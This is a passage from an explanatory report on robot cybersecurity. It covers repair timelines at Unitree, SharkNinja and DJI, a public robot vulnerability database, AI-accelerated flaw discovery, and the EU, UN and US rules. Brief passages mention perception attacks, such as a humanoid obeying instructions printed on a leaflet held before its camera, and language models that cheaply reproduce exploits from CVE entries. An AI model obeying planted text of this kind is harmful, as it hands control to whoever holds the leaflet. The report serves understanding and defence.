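Laflamme kept a dated record of how Unitree repaired the two flaws in its Go2 robot dog. He wrote to the company on 29 October 2025 and had an answer the next day. Unitree asked him to repeat the attack on newer firmware, where it failed, but he and his colleague found the second flaw the same day. The company had reproduced both attacks by 18 November. It sent out firmware 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, 118 days after the first message. (Unitree said in December that it had already released one fix, which the researchers did not test.)

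In early November, someone leaked the confidential report outside Unitree, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X without knowing that it was secret. The post was quickly removed, but the final fix came more than three months later. Laflamme first tried to reserve CVE numbers on 5 January. He still had none on 20 February, when he asked the security company VulnCheck, which reserved two within hours.

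### How long repairs have taken

| Robot | Maker first knew | Fix | Days | What owners had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | Late January 2026, according to DJI | 8 and 10 February 2026 | About 14 | Nothing |
| Unitree G1 EDU, cloud flaw | May 2026 | July 2026 | About 60 | Nothing |
| Unitree Go2 | 29 October 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 118 | Run the new firmware |
| Shark vacuums | 1 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 141 | Nothing |
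| Unitree robots, shared Bluetooth key | May 2025 | After 29 September 2025 | More than 130 | Run the new firmware |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Not public | None reported by 4 December 2026 | – | – |

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the shared Bluetooth key, had trouble reaching Unitree. From 14 May 2025 they tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, and the company set up a security address only after two weeks of discussion, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025). Unitree stopped replying in July, and the pair published their full account on 20 September. IEEE RAS reports that Makris had already posted the keys on X in July, so attackers could have had an important part of the method two months earlier.

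Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. Public records do not clearly show when each model received its fix. Exploit Intel's *Andreas Makris* lists G1 firmware below version 1.4.4 as vulnerable, which suggests that 1.4.4 contained the fix.

Unitree handled the 2026 flaws in the G1 EDU much better. According to Paganini, it added the missing ownership check to its cloud about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him $5,000, and Laflamme considered the cooperation close to ideal. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) puts his total rewards at $6,700, modest pay for about three months of research.

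The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to fix, and owners had trouble finding out whether a fix existed. On 28 August, the day after Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not confirm any fixed firmware version. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian magazine Хакер, reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared fixes for most of the flaws, but that it was unclear whether owners could get them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not tested it.

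SharkNinja's published policy promised researchers regular updates, but the company took longer than DJI or Unitree to repair its cloud. It acknowledged tokay0's report after 11 days, told him in late April that it was under review, and on 3 July promised to finish by 10 July. It missed that date, so he published on 13 July, 134 days after his report. He also told Tom's Hardware that the company had played down the flaw and questioned whether it needed a CVE number. SharkNinja closed the flaw a week after he published.

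To repair the flaw, SharkNinja only had to restrict what each vacuum's certificate could do in the company's Amazon cloud account, which required no new software on the vacuums. SharkNinja would still need to test the change, because a mistake could disconnect more than a million vacuums from their apps, but testing hardly explains 141 days. DJI repaired a similar flaw in about two weeks, according to its statement in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January, while the article describes how Sammy Azdoufal came across it and told *The Verge*, which contacted the company.

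It is less clear whether the Vision 60 has been fixed. Spain's cybersecurity institute wrote in its 2026 advisory that no solution had been reported for the three newer flaws, which affect version 5.5.0 of the control app. Ghost Robotics, which sells to armed forces, could have sent its customers a fix without announcing it, but owners can't assume it did. Hypershell, the maker of the exoskeleton, refused to take part and told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

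### When a fix exists but owners have not installed it

A cloud fix protects every connected robot at once, but a firmware fix has to be installed on each one. In 2026, Universal Robots repaired a flaw in its factory arms that let anyone who could reach a certain network port run commands on the controller. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty had reported it through two US coordination centres. The fix is in version 5.25.1 of the arms' software, and customers are not protected until they install it, according to TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot*.

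Suppose that each week a tenth of the customers who have not yet installed a fix do so. After ten weeks, about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the arms would still be vulnerable. Attackers could use that time to study the published description of the flaw and compare the old and new software to find exactly what had changed.

Robots also need a trustworthy way to receive updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. An outsider can obtain the key material and alter an update, which a robot would accept as genuine. In February 2026 the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products, but no method of getting a false update onto a robot was public then. Makris warned in 2025 that an intruder who already controls a robot can also stop it from installing new firmware. A fix released afterwards would not remove that intruder.

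### How many robot flaws have a confirmed fix

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. VicOne, the company behind the robot-dog leaflet demonstration, helped to build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November:

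| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: attack possible over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Of the reported flaws in AI software, 90% had confirmed evidence of a fix. Only eight of the 1,134 records describe an attack that requires touching the hardware. That low count probably reflects what researchers report as much as it reflects the robots themselves, since a list of software flaws will include few attacks that target LiDAR or use stickers on signs.

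Flaws outside the 49.8% may still have been repaired. A search for the G1 EDU flaws on 28 August would have found no confirmed fixed version, though Unitree had already closed the route through its cloud and released new firmware four days later. Cloud repairs are especially easy to miss because they do not change the version number on the robot. CVE records are also an unreliable guide to repairs. The forum post *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* quotes an older official definition under which the CVE list contained no information about fixes.

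However, unrecorded fixes probably do not explain the whole difference between robots and AI software. For robots to reach 90%, makers would need to have fixed 230 of the 255 flaws. That would include at least 103 of the 128 flaws with no confirmed evidence of repair, so makers would have had to fix about 80% of these without leaving a clear public record. Open-source development may also account for some of the difference, because much AI software has public code, which lets anyone see a repair, while most robot makers keep their firmware private.

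VicOne sells vulnerability assessment and monitoring to robot makers and operators, so it has an interest in figures that make robots look poorly maintained. The company says it has found more than 180 previously unknown flaws in cars and robots, according to The Robot Report. It can also issue CVE numbers itself, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers robotics platforms. Outsiders can check the counts of fixes because the database is open. The count of flaws with serious physical effects depends more on judgement, and the group stresses that these are not proven attacks.

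The database will also miss flaws that nobody records. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws in their March 2026 audit, because they think the system helps researchers gain credit rather than getting flaws repaired. SharkNinja's case supports their view, since the company closed its flaw even though no number existed when tokay0 published. But hospitals and factories that check their equipment against public lists will not find flaws that have no number.

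### Why makers are slow

The best evidence concerns makers that do not answer researchers. In May 2025 Unitree had no working address for security reports, and after four months the researchers had published a flaw that was still unrepaired. In November it launched an official reporting programme, and the following summer it repaired a cloud flaw in about two months. Both cases involved the same company and similar products, but the comparison is imperfect because the 2025 flaw was in the robots' firmware, which is harder to repair than a cloud service. Unitree also took 118 days to repair the Go2 flaw, although it always replied promptly. Laflamme thought the company had too few people working on security.

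Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say East Asian manufacturers often ignore or decline reports from foreign researchers, sometimes citing internal policy or regulation. All three companies in their audit were from China or Taiwan, so it offers no comparison with manufacturers elsewhere. Other cases fit this pattern poorly. DJI, a Chinese company, fixed its vacuums' cloud service in about two weeks, while SharkNinja, an American company, took 141 days. Ghost Robotics, also American, has reported no solution for its newer flaws.

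Some flaws spread because commercial products use research code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), all Unitree models use firmware derived from MIT Cheetah, the software of a university robot project. That firmware has since split into two main branches, one for humanoids and one for robot dogs, so a single mistake reached several product lines and Unitree had to repair each branch. The flaw in LeRobot's network connection probably also stems from the software's research origins. Shark, however, seems to have introduced its flaw later rather than inherited it from old research code, because an older firmware version on another Shark model had stricter permissions, according to CyberInsider.

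Some makers may also treat security as part of safety and assume that a certified robot is protected against attackers. This could explain why a product is sold without a password check, but it is a less convincing explanation for why a maker would ignore a detailed report of an attack. Universal Robots, whose industry is dominated by safety standards, still cooperated with the researcher and released a fix. It also reminded customers that its arms are not designed for direct access from the internet, which leaves part of the protection to the factory.

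Long machine lifetimes and the fear of downtime probably matter more to factories than to makers of household robots. A plant may have to stop a production line to update an arm, then check its safety functions again. An engineer could reasonably wait for the next planned shutdown, especially if the arm is on a separate network. Counting how many arms run the fixed version would test this explanation, but TechRadar gives no such figure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that robot makers often left flaws open for years because repairs were complex and expensive. Neither downtime nor machine age can explain the delay with the Shark vacuums, whose owners had nothing to install.

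Buyers may also put little pressure on makers. Before publishing the 2025 flaw, Makris tried to warn police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, and he says they ignored him. This is only one anecdote, and his message may never have reached the right person. There is clearer evidence that publicity prompts makers to act. SharkNinja closed its flaw a week after tokay0 published, although it had already promised a fix for 10 July and may have been close to finishing it. Unitree made its first public statement nine days after Makris and Finisterre published. It was also preparing for a stock-market listing at a value of about $7 billion, so a reputation for insecure robots could have become expensive.

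All these comparisons use a biased sample. Researchers often choose Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, as Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS. Makers of more expensive robots may repair their flaws faster or slower, but fewer outsiders have checked.

### Faster discovery with AI

The AI agent in the March 2026 audit helped find a flaw about every 11 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that three agents working in parallel would have finished the audit in about 3 hours. Specialists guided that work, but in the DJI case Azdoufal, a software engineer, also used an AI coding assistant to work out how his vacuum communicated with the company's servers.

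More capable models have since made larger discoveries outside robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which its Claude models, given only the code, found 11 of 21 known past errors. They also found new errors, including more than a hundred in one part of the Linux kernel, which many robots use. That week the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. The notice was not about robots, but robots use encryption for their updates and radio links. A maker that has to replace an encryption method must update every machine in use, including models it no longer sells.

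The number of reports could soon exceed what makers can handle. Unitree took 20 days to reproduce the two Go2 attacks. At that pace, a company that received 38 reports at once would need more than a year just to confirm them, although many would be quicker to check. The public catalogues already had a backlog before the latest models appeared. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that 93.4% of new CVE entries had waited months for the US National Vulnerability Database to analyse them.

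AI can also help with repairs. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model to code review and fixing flaws after tests showed that it could develop working attacks, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Two of the new flaws that Claude found, one in macOS and one in an open-source chip design, already have fixes. Many robot makers lack the experienced maintainers and established ways to deliver updates that these projects have.

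For robots, the evidence of faster repair is much weaker than the evidence of faster discovery. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose a defensive agent that would write, test and install fixes by itself, for example by replacing a shared password or switching off an open debugging service. They have not shown one repairing a robot. Even a password change could go wrong, because a lawnmower would lose its connection if the agent did not also update the password on the maker's server. Installing untested motor software on an exoskeleton while someone was walking in it could be dangerous.

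An AI model could probably help a small team like Unitree's reproduce attacks and write firmware fixes. It would have made less difference at SharkNinja, where the fix was to narrow a permission and the report was pending for months, or at Hypershell, which refused to accept reports. AI models also leave owners less time to install fixes. Researchers cited in the March 2026 audit used language models to reproduce working attacks from published CVE entries at an average cost of $2.77 each, so an attacker no longer needs much money or patience to exploit a robot that has missed an update.

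## Laws and standards for robot security

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how to handle reported flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is replacing this voluntary practice with legal duties, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Other EU and UN rules cover cars and machinery, while the newest US rules restrict robots based on where they are made.

A law can require a maker to follow a process, such as assessing risks and answering reports. It can also require the product to have a feature, such as a password check, or require someone to test it. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

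| Rule | Products covered | Applies | Main requirement | Attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in the EU, Great Britain and other countries that apply it | All new EU vehicles since July 2024 | Process, properties and sample tests | Names false satellite signals and sensor interference |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Process and properties | Not named |
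| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including factory arms | From 20 January 2027 | Properties | Not named, but the wording could include them |
| US Covered List | Foreign-produced drones and mobile robots | Drones since December 2025, robots since July 2026 | Place of production | Not named |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Cars with certain Chinese or Russian technology | Software from model year 2027, hardware from 2030 | Origin of technology | Not named |

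None of these rules prescribes a test with false laser pulses, a printed patch or misleading text.

### Cars

Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker first needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage cyber risks. The certificate lasts up to three years. An authority must then approve each vehicle type. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the authority checks the maker's documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections they describe. It tests only a sample of these protections, focusing on risks that the risk assessment rates as high, and may test together with the maker.

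The regulation has also applied to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Its requirements closely match those of ISO/SAE 21434, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) notes. This voluntary standard describes how to organize security work during a car's development, production and use, but does not prescribe particular protections.

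An annex to the regulation lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Its remedy for false satellite messages is to verify that messages are authentic. Ordinary civilian GPS signals contain nothing a receiver could use to verify them, so carmakers need another measure, which the regulation allows. The annex also lists interference with wireless systems or sensors, such as a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. One entry suggests comparing data from several sources. In 2023 the countries applying the regulation voted 35 to 0 to improve its examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023).

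The annex mentions neither printed patches nor misleading text. Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include both. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, so a maker could argue that a sticker on a stop sign falls outside the definition.

In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the Dutch vehicle authority RDW supported, Gao criticizes existing rules because they focus on the vehicle and neglect attacks from its surroundings. The criticism is fair for sticker attacks but too broad for satellite spoofing, which the annex lists.

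Suppose a carmaker's engineers read that sticker attacks failed on commercial cars in 28 of 30 combinations, and they rate the risk as low. They rate forged software updates and false satellite signals as high risks and build protections against both. The authority tests those protections, finds that they work and approves the car.

The maker has complied, but its car might be similar to the one that the other two combinations fooled. The authority could have tested a sticker too, because its sample need not be limited to high risks, but the regulation did not require it to.

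The United States has no equivalent approval. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the 2022 cybersecurity guidance from NHTSA, the traffic-safety agency, is voluntary. A security flaw can still lead to a recall as a safety defect, as it did after the Jeep demonstration.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a separate rule restricting vehicle connectivity systems and automated-driving software with links to China or Russia. As adopted, the rule did not cover heavy trucks. It could keep out a supplier that a foreign government might pressure, but it doesn't make compliant cars harder to fool.

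### Factory robots and other machines

Factories and robot makers use two main sets of security standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers cyber threats to industrial robots only where they affect safety. In IEC 62443, a series on industrial control systems, one part describes a secure development process and another lists properties that components should have, such as user authentication, at four levels of security. These properties control access and protect software and data traffic, but a robot arm with all of them could still misjudge an object because of a pattern printed on it.

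The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make some protection compulsory from 20 January 2027. Under it, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against deliberate corruption, and the machine must record changes to its software. That record would help investigators if someone altered a robot arm's safety settings. But a change that ruined parts without endangering anyone would probably fall outside these requirements.

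Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This wording is broad enough to include a laser aimed at a warehouse robot's safety scanner, but the regulation does not list which attacks count as foreseeable. A maker could argue that nobody has attacked a warehouse this way, while an injured worker could point to years of published LiDAR attacks.

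Some machines that use machine learning for safety functions will need an outside assessment, but only if their behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". A perception model that stops learning before sale may not meet that description. The regulation also excludes road vehicles, aircraft and most household appliances, so it would not normally cover a robot vacuum.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

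The Cyber Resilience Act covers most household robots and many industrial ones. It also covers cloud services that a product needs to perform its functions, so it would apply to flaws like those in Shark's and DJI's vacuum services. It excludes medical devices, certified aviation products, products developed exclusively for defence, and cars under EU vehicle approval. Systems used in those cars are still covered when sold separately, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

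The European Commission has drafted an act that would also exclude motorcycles and similar vehicles. In the draft, the Commission describes the protection under Regulation 155 as comparable. The comparison is reasonable for software and networks, but it means little for attacks on perception because neither law requires a test for them.

The reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A maker must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty continues after the maker stops supporting a product (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*).

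A researcher's private report does not trigger this duty by itself. The researcher who reported the Shark flaw, for example, was not a malicious attacker. The hostile Ecovacs takeovers would probably have triggered it if they had happened after September 2026 and the company had known that the intruders exploited a flaw.

The remaining duties under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) apply from 11 December 2027. Products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorized access. Makers must provide a contact address for reporting flaws, follow a disclosure policy, test regularly and fix flaws "without delay". They must normally supply security updates free of charge.

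These duties cover failures such as Unitree's lack of an address for reports and Hypershell's refusal to accept them. But the Act sets no deadline in days for repairs, so authorities and courts would have to decide whether 141 days counts as a delay. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes more than 80 pages of non-binding Commission guidance from July 2026 that authorities should consult.

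Most of these requirements do not apply to a robot sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. A compliant robot could still be vulnerable to attacks on its perception. For example, a humanoid with individual keys, signed updates and a well-run reporting programme might follow instructions printed on a leaflet held in front of its camera.

### Does AI make the certificate worthless?

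In July 2026, Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argued that AI has already overtaken the Cyber Resilience Act. He works at Alias Robotics and co-wrote the March 2026 audit of three consumer robots. The Act, he argues, relies on four assumptions:

- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws when the product goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to notice.
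- Repairs keep pace with discovery.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if the first assumption fails, because makers can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws. Failure of the other three is more serious. An unchanged robot could pass its assessment one week and become easy to attack the next, after someone releases a better AI tool. The Act requires a new assessment only if the product changes substantially, so the certificate would remain valid and buyers might trust the robot more than they should.

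His evidence includes 3,549 pairs of flaws and working attacks. The median time between a flaw's disclosure and an attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the trend. If the pairs are grouped by year of disclosure, attackers have had about eight years to exploit a flaw from 2018 but less than two to exploit one from 2025, so the 2025 median could not have reached 771 days. The sample also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, and it isn't specific to robots.

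His point about discovery has become stronger since July, as newer models have found many more flaws in widely used software. But the Act requires regular testing and repairs after sale as well as an assessment at the time of sale, so the maker must act on a newly discovered flaw even if the certificate does not change. Mayoral-Vilches replies that scheduled updates are too slow against attacks prepared within hours. His objection is a good reason for faster repairs, but a slow legal duty to repair is still better than none.

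Many known robot flaws could also have been found without advanced AI. Anyone who checks a robot before sale can find a shared key or a default administrator password. A law that removed such mistakes would be useful even if AI kept finding subtler ones. The Act's stated reasons are widespread flaws, inconsistent updates and buyers who cannot tell which products are secure. When buyers cannot tell, a careful maker has trouble charging more than a careless one. Mayoral-Vilches accepts that giving buyers a reliable signal of security is a valuable aim.

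He proposes continuous certification, with an AI agent that keeps testing and defending each product. In his tests, a defensive system reduced the share of objectives that an attacking agent achieved from 79% to 14% on a Unitree G1, and from 75% to 8% on a Hookii lawnmower. The defended mower stopped safely, so an attacker could still have kept it from working.

The defensive system is Alias Robotics' own product, the Robot Immune System, and a law requiring continuous AI defence would create demand for such products. The argument may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the tests before regulators rely on the figures. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that a defensive agent gives attackers another target and that the requirement would impose costs on small makers.

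### US limits on foreign robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. New models of listed equipment cannot receive the authorization required to import or sell them. The agency added foreign-produced drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025, as Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected, First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* reports. It added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July 2026.

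The robot category on the FCC's Covered List applies to machines that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any docking station, and have sensors, a network connection and control software. It includes humanoids, robot dogs, vacuums and lawnmowers, but not cars or fixed factory arms. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of its component cost. The list names no country, but lawyers widely understand it to target China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

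An FCC fact sheet lists among the government's reasons the danger that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* says the government also cited a case in which someone gained access to as many as 7,000 robots in American homes. This appears to be the DJI case, although not all of those vacuums were in the United States. The case shows that the danger is real, but not that it arose from where the robots were made.

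The FCC's restriction on new foreign robots could prevent a foreign maker from putting a deliberate backdoor into new models. It would not stop the sale of an American-made robot that accepted commands from anyone on its network. Owners can keep their existing robots, and shops can continue to sell models that are already authorized. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes a promise that these robots may receive software fixes until at least 1 January 2029. If the permission ended then, some owners would have robots whose software nobody could legally fix.

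### Effects so far

The US list most clearly affects market access. Makers can apply for an exemption by disclosing their ownership and supply chains and submitting a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals, Providing A Path For US* (2026) lists exemptions for the vacuum maker Matic and several other robot companies, as well as earlier ones for Husqvarna's lawnmowers and ANSCER's warehouse robots. By 31 October, 13 makers had exemptions, but Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs did not (Schock, *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, 2026). The exemptions depend on the companies keeping to their production plans (ExecutiveGov, *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval*, 2026), so they are evidence of changed business plans rather than safer designs.

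Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because adapting the older model's electronics to Regulation 155 would have been too expensive. The regulation can therefore remove a car from the market, but this example does not show whether compliant cars resist attacks that use stickers or lasers.

It is too early to judge the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties are less than three months old. Unitree may have opened its reporting programme to prepare for the law, but it had also just received bad publicity over its shared Bluetooth key.
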